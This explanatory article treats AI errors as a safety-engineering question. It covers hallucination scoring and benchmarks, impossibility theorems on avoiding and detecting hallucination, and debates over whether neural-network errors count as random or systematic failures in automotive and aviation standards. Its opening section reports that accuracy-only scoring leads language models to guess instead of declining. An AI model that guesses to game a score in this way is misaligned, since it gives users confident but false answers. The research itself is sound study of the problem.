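| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
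|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of existing tests, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. They expect separate hallucination tests to have little influence as long as the best-known rankings reward guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both wrong and correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.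 When the instructions stated how the test would score errors, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. (At zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Fewer than 75% of their answers were therefore correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9, even though the instructions specified how confident they should be before answering.

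The experiment shows that the choice of scoring can reverse a developer's decision about a safeguard. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination results from past scoring, because the researchers changed the instructions and the scoring but not the training. Developers can still correct a model's guessing if they caused it by rewarding guesses, but no scoring rule can supply a fact, such as a birthday, that is missing from the data.

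### A wrong answer for every program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion from the theory of computation. They assume that every question has exactly one correct output, and say that a model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it gives some other output to at least one question. Their proof lists all the models in question and constructs a truth that contradicts each of them somewhere:

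| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | yes | yes |

The truth in each column is the opposite of the answer in bold, so every model is wrong at least once. The same construction works for an infinite list of models and questions, and a variant makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. These results don't depend on how large the models are or how much data they have.

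However, the theorem guarantees only that any given model would be wrong under some possible set of correct answers, which is constructed for the proof and is not the truth about our world. The same guarantee applies to any program that always produces an output, including a pocket calculator, and engineers don't conclude that calculators are unsafe. The theorem also gives no error rate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that errors which are unavoidable in this sense can still be rare enough not to matter.

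Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not cover models that receive information from databases or other tools. They still conclude that nobody should let a language model make safety-critical decisions without such aids or human control. This may be good advice, but the theorem does not establish it, because the theorem does not identify any safety-critical question that a model must get wrong.

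Their argument is stronger for tasks that provably need more computation than a model can perform. The number of steps needed to list every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet doubles with each extra letter. A model whose running time grows more slowly cannot complete the list once $n$ is large enough, but it can still output that the list is too long.

### Detecting false statements automatically

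If a model can't avoid hallucinating, another program might be able to detect its hallucinations. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats detection as a game. A detector receives true statements one at a time and can check, for any statement, whether the model would produce it. After finitely many steps, the detector must settle permanently on the right verdict about whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

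Suppose that whole numbers stand for statements and that the model can produce all of them. The true ones are either the numbers from 1 up to some unknown limit or all whole numbers, so the model hallucinates only if there is a limit. If a detector has been given the numbers from 1 to 1,000 as examples of true statements, the limit may be 1,000, or there may be none. The same uncertainty remains after any finite number of examples, so no rule can correctly decide in every case whether the model hallucinates.

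Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements alone is possible exactly when a learner could identify the whole set of true statements from the same examples. Such identification is impossible for most collections of candidate sets. Their example, the multiples of an unknown whole number, is an exception because the smallest number that ever appears identifies the set, but the theorem doesn't depend on this example.

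If the detector receives false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of candidate sets, because the detector can check whether the model produces any of those statements. Examples of what to reject help in the same way with unfamiliar images. But the guarantee requires that someone eventually label every possible statement, and it sets no limit on how long the detector may take. It also covers only whether the model ever hallucinates, while a user wants to know whether a particular answer is false.

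Imperfect detection can still be useful. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and had language models judge the answers. On hallucinations he already knew about, the judges reached an F1 score of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught. Several models made no false statements, but a test based on one person's biography is too small to show that these models rarely hallucinate.

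### Errors and abstentions in current models

Post-training can make a model's probabilities less reliable even as it makes the model more truthful. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. Kalai and Vempala cite these measurements as consistent with their theorem. But OpenAI measured the model's confidence in its answers, and the theorem does not imply that this kind of calibration must get worse.

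Developers' own figures for recent models depend on how they measure. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found from archived copies of the launch announcement that OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, then changed it to 2% the same day. OpenAI also changed the rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said the corrections were meant to give the best estimate of performance. Astra's rate was much lower than Sol's both before and after the change, so the comparison is more reliable than either absolute figure.

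Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is an independent test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. In November 2025, even the best models scored just above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, at 67.

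Subtracting a model's net score from its accuracy gives its share of wrong answers. The table does this for Fable 5.2 and for two models that had the highest accuracy earlier in 2026, when Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 a net score of 20 and, some months later, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 43:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
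|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Wrong answers fell by two-thirds from the first model to the last, mostly because the later models answered more questions correctly. The share of questions declined or partly answered hardly changed. Before the last result, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the real gain is probably larger.

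The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate in December 2026, at 4%. They declined or only partly answered about 96% of the questions they did not get right, so they gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. But they must also have declined or only partly answered at least about a third of all questions. Fable 5.2 took the top three net scores at different settings, the lowest of them 64, so the Gemini models scored no higher than 64. At a 4% hallucination rate, that means they answered no more than about 65% of questions correctly.

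Which behaviour is better depends on the penalty for an error. About 87% of Fable 5.2's answers were correct, which is a good result at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 9, the same answers would score −29. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would score above zero at that penalty if it answered more than about 27% of the questions correctly. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty, but the four models from 2025 did not decline often enough even when their instructions stated it.

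## Whether a network's error is a systematic or a random failure

Researchers report neural networks' missed detections, calibration errors and hallucinations as frequencies. Safety engineers use frequencies for random failures of hardware, which wears out. They class all software failures as systematic and control them through rigorous development. A neural network is software, but nobody wrote its rules, and its developers release it knowing that it will get some fraction of inputs wrong. Engineers disagree about whether to treat its errors as random or systematic failures.

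### The same output every time

Most networks in safety-related designs stop learning before they enter service. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that such a network is a fixed function. If it gives a wrong output for some input, it will give the same wrong output whenever that input recurs. Pai therefore calls its errors systematic.

When a colleague on a mailing list for safety engineers traced the failures of learned systems to deterministic causes in the learning process, the environment and the data, Ladkin (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, asked whether the process was really deterministic, given the trillions of rounded numbers involved. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum may depend on the order of the additions. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first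 two numbers first, and 0.6 if it starts with the last two. Chips that do many additions in parallel don't always keep the same order. But these differences normally change an answer only when two classes are almost tied, and developers can keep the order fixed. The detector that missed the pedestrian on the wet evening scored "background" 3.5 points above "pedestrian", so rounding is very unlikely to explain that miss.

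In a paper published by the security firm Trail of Bits in March 2023, Khlaaf takes the systematic view and therefore objects to AI researchers borrowing methods from hardware safety, such as failure modes and effects analysis. In that method, engineers list the ways each part can break and what would follow. Such methods assume that engineers know what every part should do and have measured how often parts of that type fail. They examine parts one at a time, so they miss failures that arise when working parts interact. Khlaaf argues that measuring software by its random failures is infeasible and would not uncover the design flaws that cause it to fail.

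Khlaaf prefers to rely on rigorous development, but acknowledges that much of what makes it effective for ordinary software, including formal verification, does not yet work for learned models. Developers design the learning process but do not directly specify what the model learns, so failures remain even when they follow every recommended procedure. Khlaaf proposes extending formal checks to the origin and handling of the data.

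Khlaaf's argument does not reject all probabilities, since Khlaaf's own method of risk assessment combines a hazard's severity with its likelihood. Khlaaf calls finding that likelihood for AI systems an open problem. Khlaaf also describes the behaviour of learned models as non-deterministic, which fits poorly with calling their failures systematic.

### Inputs as random draws

Aravantinos and Schlicht agree that a network is software and should in principle have only systematic failures, but they argue that it also shows a kind of pseudo-randomness. In their example, two images are identical except that the pedestrian stands slightly to the side in one, and the network may detect the pedestrian in only one of them. This behavior is not strictly random, because the inputs differ.

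Aravantinos and Schlicht reply that the same is true of hardware. If a relay worked yesterday and fails today in what looks like the same situation, its physical state has changed, but nobody can record the state of every atom. Engineers cannot foresee how a small difference will affect the outcome in a relay or a network, whereas they can work it out for a hand-written program by following its rules. Aravantinos and Schlicht conclude that run-time diagnostics, which engineers mostly use against random hardware failures, also make sense for networks.

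The analogy is imperfect because engineers can save an image and show a network the same pixels as often as they like, but they can't return a relay to the exact state in which it failed. The randomness also depends on what people currently understand. Aravantinos and Schlicht limit their claim to as long as nobody can explain how a deep network reaches its answers, so better explanations would make some of these failures predictable.

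Delseny and colleagues, engineers and researchers from aviation, rail and car companies and research institutes, go further. They hold that learned models have both random and systematic errors, and that software standards don't apply to these models as written because the standards address only systematic errors. In their view, a model's specification should include an acceptable error rate, as a hardware part's does. They reason partly that a learned function depends on its training sample, so another sample would have produced a different function. That is true, but the variation occurs before release, and the car carries one particular network whose errors are already determined.

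What does vary in service is the input. Pai defines the probability of failure of a fixed network $f$ as

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network answers wrongly for input $x$ and 0 if it answers correctly, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often that input occurs in use. The first factor comes from the network and contains no randomness. All the randomness is in the second, which describes the world the network operates in.

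### Replaying the missed pedestrian

Suppose investigators run the detector 1,000 times on the image from the wet evening, and it misses the pedestrian every time. Repeating an experiment is the usual way to estimate a probability, but as Aravantinos and Schlicht observe, rerunning a network only returns the same result. The investigators then show the detector images of 10,000 pedestrians it has never seen, and it misses the pedestrian in 36 of them, which no engineer could have picked out beforehand.

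These two results are compatible because the probability of a miss is 100% for that exact image and 0.36% for a pedestrian drawn at random from the test. Similarly, each of the fixed coins described earlier gives the same result on every toss, but a coin drawn at random still has an even chance of showing heads.

The 0.36% is not a property of the network alone. In the following example, one detector with one set of weights operates in two cities:

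| Conditions | Misses | Share of pedestrians, dry city | Share of pedestrians, rainy city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 0.1% | 80% | 40% |
| Wet daylight | 0.5% | 15% | 30% |
| Wet and dark | 4.0% | 5% | 30% |
| **All conditions** | | **0.36% missed** | **1.39% missed** |

The detector is almost four times as likely to miss a pedestrian in the rainy city, although it would give the same answer to the same image in either place. A failure rate therefore means little without a description of the conditions, so Pai treats a careful account of how often different inputs occur as a key part of defining the operational design domain, the conditions a system is designed for. Street conditions can't be described as briefly as the conditions that affect hardware failure rates. Electronics age faster in heat, for example, but a few measurements such as temperature and load describe their conditions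 fairly well.

Khlaaf's objection also applies to this example. In the dry city, 5% of pedestrians appear in wet and dark conditions, but they account for 56% of the misses. An engineer who looked only at the overall rate of 0.36% would overlook a weakness that more training images from wet nights might reduce. Treating the errors as systematic encourages people to look for such patterns.

That search will not find a cause for every miss, which is why a rate is more useful for a network than for a hand-written program. Pai's formula would also work for the program, but programmers fix the failures they find, so the old rate no longer applies. Developers who retrain a detector on the 36 missed images may correct those misses, but retraining also changes how the network processes every other image, so it can cause new misses, and the rate on new pedestrians may hardly change. The developers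 then release the product knowing its error rate but not which inputs it will fail on.

### Where the comparison with hardware breaks down

Hardware engineers often multiply failure probabilities. If a relay fails on one demand in 1,000, two relays that fail independently both fail on one demand in a million. Two copies of the same neural network detector bring no such gain, because both miss the same images. Two detectors trained separately will differ somewhat but may share many errors, particularly if they learned from the same data.

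Successive camera images raise the same problem. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A lost warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also watching for signs, and aviation guidance allows such failures at up to $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. Pai divides this allowance among the system's parts and adjusts for an average of two signs per flight, which lets the learned component miss roughly one sign in 5,000. The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if enough of them show it.

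Suppose that six detections out of 12 are enough, and that the network misses the sign in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the system overlooks about one sign in 20,000, well within the limit. Now suppose instead that one sign in ten is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images, and that the network always recognises the others. The error rate per image is still 10%, but the system overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Engineers can often justify assuming that separate pieces of hardware fail independently, but they have to demonstrate independence for a network's successive answers.

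### A share of the failure budget

If a network's failure probability is meaningful, it can go into the same calculation as the hardware's. Braband and Schäbe propose this for IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. They interpret the standard as requiring a predictable system, in which good development makes systematic failures negligible and random failures are rare enough. A learned model is predictable only in a statistical sense, so they would count its dangerous errors toward the allowance for random failures.

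A function at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe suggest giving half of this 0.1 probability to the hardware and half to the algorithm. They split the algorithm's 0.05 equally between a limit on the calculated rate of dangerous errors and an allowance for the chance that the developers estimated the model's parameters wrongly from their sample of data.

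Their scheme is demanding for the crude detector described earlier, which tells pedestrians from posts by width alone. To miss no more than 2.5% of pedestrians, the detector needs a threshold of 30.4 cm, which also makes it raise a false alarm for 48% of posts. At SIL 4, the strictest level, the total allowance is 0.0001, of which the same split leaves 0.000025 for missed pedestrians. The detector would then brake for 98% of posts.

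Braband and Schäbe attribute these failures to random behaviour of the software itself, but replaying an image gives the same output. Their arithmetic still works because a probability of failure on demand is an average over demands, provided the data represent those demands. The reserve for misleading samples covers an unlucky draw of images from the right city, but not images from the wrong city. They also warn that unrepresentative data or an unsuitable type of model could introduce systematic flaws, so their budget supplements the usual precautions.

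Delseny and colleagues propose that engineers decide where to put their effort by comparing a model's error rate with the acceptable risk. If the error rate is far above the acceptable risk, stricter development can't lower it enough, and the system needs a safeguard that is independent of the model. If the error rate is close to the acceptable risk, the model's errors and ordinary engineering faults must together stay within that risk, and developers must also follow the existing standards. If the error rate is far below it, only the engineering faults matter. A detector that misses 139 pedestrians in 10,000 would need the independent safeguard for almost any braking function.

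### The argument over aviation standards

In aviation, the question has divided standards writers. Authorities set numerical limits for failures, and engineers derive limits for the hardware from them. Software instead gets a development assurance level, from A (strictest) to E, which determines how rigorous its development must be. According to Pai, the current software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a standard for learned components (SAE's ARP6983, EUROCAE's ED-324).

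The committee was discussing whether a learned model has failure modes and failure rates when Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, put the question to other safety engineers. Pai reported that opinions were divided as they had been over conventional software. Pai also thought that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was contradicting itself by accepting failure modes and rates for learned models in a draft of its guidance while maintaining that software has neither.

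EASA kept this approach in the final version of its concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02, in March 2024. Applicants should list the ways in which a learned component can fail. Where the safety assessment needs numbers, they should choose performance measures that give a conservative estimate of each failure's probability, and add a margin for the difference between performance on development data and in operation. EASA cautions that the resulting figures are averages. In a footnote citing Delseny and colleagues, it also concedes that relating probability in machine learning to probability in safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. If a design relies on duplicated components, applicants should check that their errors are uncorrelated.

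*AI Safety* (2025), presented at the European Rotorcraft Forum, links the performance measures of a yes-or-no detector directly to its failure mode and uses this link to set safety requirements. For example, if the detector finds 98% of obstacles in a representative test, the probability that it misses the next one is about 2%.

EASA still assigns an assurance level to each learned component, and it will initially accept only airborne components that contain no items at level A or B. Whether this combination is contradictory depends on what "software has no failure rate" means. The claim is false if taken literally, since Pai's formula gives any fixed program a failure rate once the inputs are specified, but it is reasonable as a rule about evidence, because nobody can measure the rate of failures that developers remove as soon as they find them. A learned model's errors are often frequent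 enough for their rate to be measured, which justifies an exception to the rule.

The standards committee used different terms in its August 2025 presentation of its seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It said that a deployed learned model "is software" and is either correct and qualified for use or incorrect and not qualified. It counted only the supporting hardware, such as sensors and processors, as random. But the committee also equated safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and the acceptance of some errors, so "correct" must mean that the model meets a requirement that tolerates mistakes. For example, a detector required to find 98% of signs can miss one and still be correct in this sense.

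The remaining disagreement is partly about how to treat the 2%. EASA wants it in the safety assessment as a probability of failure, while the committee's draft makes it part of a performance requirement. The choice affects safety if engineers leave the model out of their failure calculations, as they do with ordinary software, because they would then calculate the risk of a lost warning from the hardware alone. Pai's 2025 method avoids this problem by deriving the performance requirement from the numerical limit for the whole system. Pai expects authorities eventually to require both an assurance level and a numerical limit for learned components.

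### Standards still in draft

Neither the standard nor EASA's latest proposals are final. SAE's first ballot on the standard closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the web page of its half of the committee, lists ED-324 as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 and supporting information for June 2027. The same page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is hard to reconcile with the committee's statement that a deployed model is software and is either correct or not.

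The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. For aircraft, it will go no higher than assurance level C, which is also EASA's limit. For ground-based air traffic software, the draft allows a level of criticality that EASA's concept paper excludes.

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying it would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in use. It also quotes regulatory specialists at the training company CAE, who say applicants would have to assess both traditional failure modes and new hazards specific to AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported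 that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's (2026) list of its recent work, prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, includes only the first proposal.

In June 2026 the agency also released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to further AI techniques and to advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent (EASA, 2026). That would change the assessment of a system like Pai's, where missing a "No Entry" sign counts as minor because a pilot is also looking for the sign. Without a pilot, the same error rate could be unacceptable.

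## The case for a separate failure category

Some engineers call a neural network's errors systematic and others call them random, but both categories predate the use of networks in cars. Engineers could add a new category instead. International standards for road vehicles already cover more than these two categories, since they include shortcomings that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. A German rule instead treats AI as a third kind of technology, alongside hardware and software.

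### Functional insufficiency

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, deals with hazards in cars whose parts all work as built. Burton and Herd explain in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that the standard is concerned with functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, neither of which is a software bug or a hardware failure. A functional insufficiency is a hidden shortcoming in the system's specification or performance. A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that exposes it. For the pedestrian missed on the wet evening, the insufficiency might be that the detector is poor at recognising dark clothing in bad light, and the triggering condition would be the person in the dark coat.

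*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) describes a case where the specification is at fault. An automated car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step out. If nobody specified that hidden areas may contain people, the car may be going too fast to stop. The detector has made no error, because the pedestrian was not visible.

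Developers who follow ISO 21448 try to find as many triggering conditions as possible, make the car safe under each, and keep the number of unknown ones small. They can't expect to eliminate every error of a learned model. Burton and Herd write that some will inevitably remain in any realistic application, so they replace a requirement on every input with a requirement on a probability:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{the output for } i \text{ meets the guarantee} \mid i \text{ meets the assumptions}\big) \ge AC$$

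Here $i$ is an input sampled at the rate it occurs in use, the assumptions describe the conditions the system is designed for, and $AC$ is the acceptance criterion. Suppose the guarantee is that the detector recognises a pedestrian, and $AC$ is 99.5%. The detector misses 0.36% of pedestrians in the dry city and 1.39% in the rainy city, so it is acceptable only in the dry one.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles from December 2024, builds on this approach. According to its introduction, in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), developers should handle malfunctions by adapting ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. Unlike ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that does not interpret the car's surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. The scope statement in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* lists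 "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" as sources of risk, so the specification already adds output insufficiencies to the two classical categories.

### The German rule

VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, has published a family of documents, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, for what it calls autonomous/cognitive systems. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *VDE-AR-E 2842-61-1* describes its life cycle as analogous to that of IEC 61508. The idea of AI as a third technology comes from the white paper that inspired the rule, Putzer and Wozniak's *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (October 2020). The paper points out that programmers can attach a written requirement to each unit of ordinary software and trace it to the code. A neural network has no such units, and its requirements are implicit in the training data, so a developer can't point to the part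 of the network that fulfils a particular requirement.

They therefore give AI its own branch of the development process. For the pedestrian detector, it would work roughly as follows:

1. System engineers give the AI team the detector's requirements, along with a trustworthiness performance level (TPL), a single grade for how demanding those requirements are.
2. The team chooses an "AI blueprint", a template process for the type of AI in question. The blueprint for a network trained on labelled examples covers data preparation, network design, training and several rounds of testing.
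3. The team returns the trained detector with an uncertainty confidence indicator (UCI), a value for the trustworthiness that its methods and measurements have achieved.

A separate process does not by itself require a separate kind of failure, since hardware and software also have separate processes and systematic failures occur in both. The proposed third category, uncertainty-related failure, would contain wrong outputs that arise from a learned model's residual uncertainty. Putzer and Wozniak do not use that term or define such a category. They also give no formula for the UCI and leave the definition of this "confidence parameter" to later papers.

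This is a serious gap, because two teams could measure the same detector in different ways and report different indicators. In 2020, Braband and Schäbe similarly complained that an earlier proposal for an AI failure rate lacked a concise definition. A failure probability has a clear meaning once someone specifies the inputs and what counts as an error, but an indicator that combines methods, metrics and measures needs a rule for combining them.

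The rule has developed since the white paper. VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025) lists a July 2025 edition of the part on hardware, software and AI components as valid. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, recommended the rule when only some parts were available, but found it academic in places and noted that it did not yet define "risk" or "hazard". The institute points out that software that detects cancer in a CT scan is not an autonomous/cognitive system under the rule. Such software has the same kind of residual error as a pedestrian detector, so a failure category for learned models would need a wider scope than the rule has.

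### The argument and its weak points

The case for the third category can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Some wrong outputs remain after correct development.
2. They differ in cause from systematic failures and from random hardware failures.
3. Controlling them takes different measures.
4. They therefore need a category of their own.

A sceptic can argue that errors persist after correct development only because nobody has yet done the work to remove them. Temperature scaling corrects much overconfidence with little computation, and newer language models give far fewer wrong answers than older ones. A company with poor data will also have more remaining errors than its competitors, and should not be able to call the difference inherent.

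However, the detector that sees only widths cannot get below an error rate of 15.9%, no matter how much work goes into it. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, likewise describes residual uncertainty as usually unavoidable in models trained on data. The premise holds for a detector's errors as a group, but it is much harder to establish for a particular miss, since a better network might have caught it. The category would have to depend on what developers could reasonably achieve at the time of release. That need not disqualify it, since engineers still call relay failures random even though better manufacturing reduces their rate.

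**Is the cause different?** The IEC's definition of a systematic failure covers nearly everything, because the cause can be removed by changing the design, the documentation "or other relevant factors". Collecting more images and adding a radar are both such changes. On this reading, even missing the pedestrian hidden by fog is a systematic failure, because a different sensor would have prevented it. *The application of artificial intelligence in functional safety*, guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, includes the heading "Avoiding systematic errors due to data" in its contents list.

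Defenders of a third category can reply that the definition of a systematic failure requires a specific cause, and that for many misses nobody can identify one. Retraining may also cause new misses. These are good reasons to doubt that the usual treatment for systematic failures will work, but the network's output for a given image is still deterministic.

Uncertainty is also a poor way to distinguish the new category from the classical ones, because they involve it too. For example, an engineer may not know when a worn relay will fail. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey of research on computers that control physical equipment, treats faults and failures as a category of uncertainty, the reverse of the proposal, and found that category in 44 of 186 papers.

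Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, more clearly separates errors caused by software or hardware faults in running the model from errors caused by insufficiencies in the trained model itself, which certain inputs expose. Burton leaves the first kind to the existing functional safety standards. Investigators could often tell the two apart by running the same image through a verified copy of the network on healthy hardware. If the copy recognises a pedestrian that the original missed, something went wrong in running the original. If the copy misses the pedestrian too, the problem is in what the network learned. The test doesn't show whether the model was developed well, because a detector whose annotators marked every wheelchair user as background would also fail on healthy hardware.

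A detector that has learned the wrong boundary between pedestrians and background needs better data, tests that represent the streets where it will be used, and a car that can tolerate the detector's errors. Code reviews and spare processors do little to help. Few people dispute this, but the objection to a separate failure category is that ISO 21448 already calls for such work, so the category would only add a name.

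Putzer and Wozniak argue that existing standards, including ISO 21448, implicitly assume a closed environment. That is hard to accept for ISO 21448, since one of its main aims is to reduce unknown triggering conditions. They are more convincing when they say that IEC 61508 addresses malfunctions but not how well a system performs its intended task. ISO 21448 is a road vehicle standard, so the makers of a factory robot or a train can't simply apply it, although Burton and Herd think its concepts would work more widely. Functional insufficiency is also a broader idea than uncertainty-related failure. It includes the case where developers forgot to consider a hidden pedestrian, which they can fix by adding a requirement but not by reporting an error rate for the detector.

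Nolte and colleagues raise the more basic objection that researchers, standards and regulators separate AI-related problems too strictly from others, when much of the difficulty comes from driving in a world that nobody can specify completely. The hidden pedestrian is just as much of a problem for a car with hand-written software. They recommend first analysing which behaviour of the car would be hazardous, and only then looking for causes in the hardware, the sensors or the AI. They accept that some problems are specific to learned models, such as whether the training data cover the possible inputs and why a slight change to an image can change the output.

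This objection is stronger against treating AI as a separate technology than against creating a separate category of failure. A well-defined category would exclude the hidden pedestrian, because the detector's output was correct. It also could not be limited to neural networks, because the crude detector that compares a width with a threshold has an unavoidable error rate whether a developer learned the threshold from data or worked it out by hand.

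A separate failure category could excuse poor work. A company that had collected only daylight images could attribute its misses at dusk to residual uncertainty and stop investigating. Khlaaf's warning that counting random failures doesn't help uncover design flaws applies here too. The company would be under less pressure to explain a miss once it was counted in an expected rate.

The hardware category offers a partial answer. Manufacturers must still keep the rate of random failures within a limit, and they cannot call a failure random if the chip failed because an engineer specified the wrong one. A third category could have similar requirements. Before using it, a company might have to show that its data was correctly labelled and covered the intended operating conditions, and that it had tried the obvious alternatives. The detector's remaining errors would then count against a limit,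 as in Braband and Schäbe's failure budget. Without such requirements, the category would make it easier to neglect the detector's weaknesses.

The three premises support a new category for counting errors better than they support a new category of cause. Engineers need somewhere to count errors they expect but can't predict individually, and if they call all of a network's errors systematic, they may leave those errors out of the calculation. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 already covers them under "output insufficiencies". Other industries have more to gain from a new category, provided its definition specifies what developers must have done before using it.

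### Classifying errors by their source

A failure category doesn't indicate how to reduce the errors in it. Several researchers therefore classify uncertainty by where it comes from.

Kläs and Vollmer distinguish three sources of uncertainty: the limits of the model, the quality of the input and the scope of use. Adler's slides from Fraunhofer IESE, *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme*, apply these sources to a running system. A car's neural network can be wrong because of what it failed to learn, because rain has degraded the image, or because the car is somewhere the developers did not plan for. In Adler's diagram, a rain sensor provides evidence about input quality and a satellite position about scope.

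Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, start instead from what the developers know. They add a third type to aleatoric (or "aleatory") and epistemic uncertainty. Ontological uncertainty means that the developers' picture of the world leaves out something relevant, and that they are unaware of the omission. In their example, a camera system sorts objects into cars and pedestrians, but other objects exist as well:

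| True object | Share of objects | Identified as car | Identified as pedestrian | Car or pedestrian, unclear which | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 60% | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Pedestrian | 30% | 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Unknown | 10% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

The shares in the second column represent aleatory uncertainty, because even someone who knows them can't tell which object will come next. The "unclear" column represents the developers' epistemic uncertainty about how well the system works, not an output of the system, so the chance that the system identifies a pedestrian correctly is somewhere between 90% and 95%. The last row represents ontological uncertainty. Its figures add up to only 90%, so the table is best read as an illustration. On these numbers, the system overlooks unknown objects about five times as often as pedestrians (7% of all objects against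 1.35%), and more pictures of cars and pedestrians would not change that.

Gansch and Adee recommend further observation to reduce epistemic uncertainty. For ontological uncertainty, they recommend analyzing the environment afresh and monitoring after release to catch surprises. They admit that the boundary between the two is blurred, and suggest telling them apart by how surprising a new observation is. That depends on the team, since a fallen mattress may surprise one team even though another already has it on a checklist.

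Burton and Herd trace insufficiencies to three sources. The input space and task can be too complex to specify, the data can be incomplete or wrongly labelled, and the model can be too simple or too flexible for the job. These sources follow the order of development, so the source of an insufficiency suggests which stage to revisit.

### Five failures of the pedestrian detector

The schemes are easiest to compare on specific cases. In the following five, a failing memory chip corrupts one of the detector's weights; annotators have marked all wheelchair users as background; the detector mistakes a fallen mattress for a pedestrian because the training data contained no mattresses; fog hides a pedestrian completely; and the detector misses the person in the dark coat on the wet evening. Applying each scheme's definitions gives these results, starting with the failure categories:

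| Failure | Classical pair | ISO 21448 | Classical pair plus uncertainty-related failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chip | Random hardware | Not covered (left to ISO 26262) | Random hardware |
| Wheelchair users | Systematic | Functional insufficiency | Systematic |
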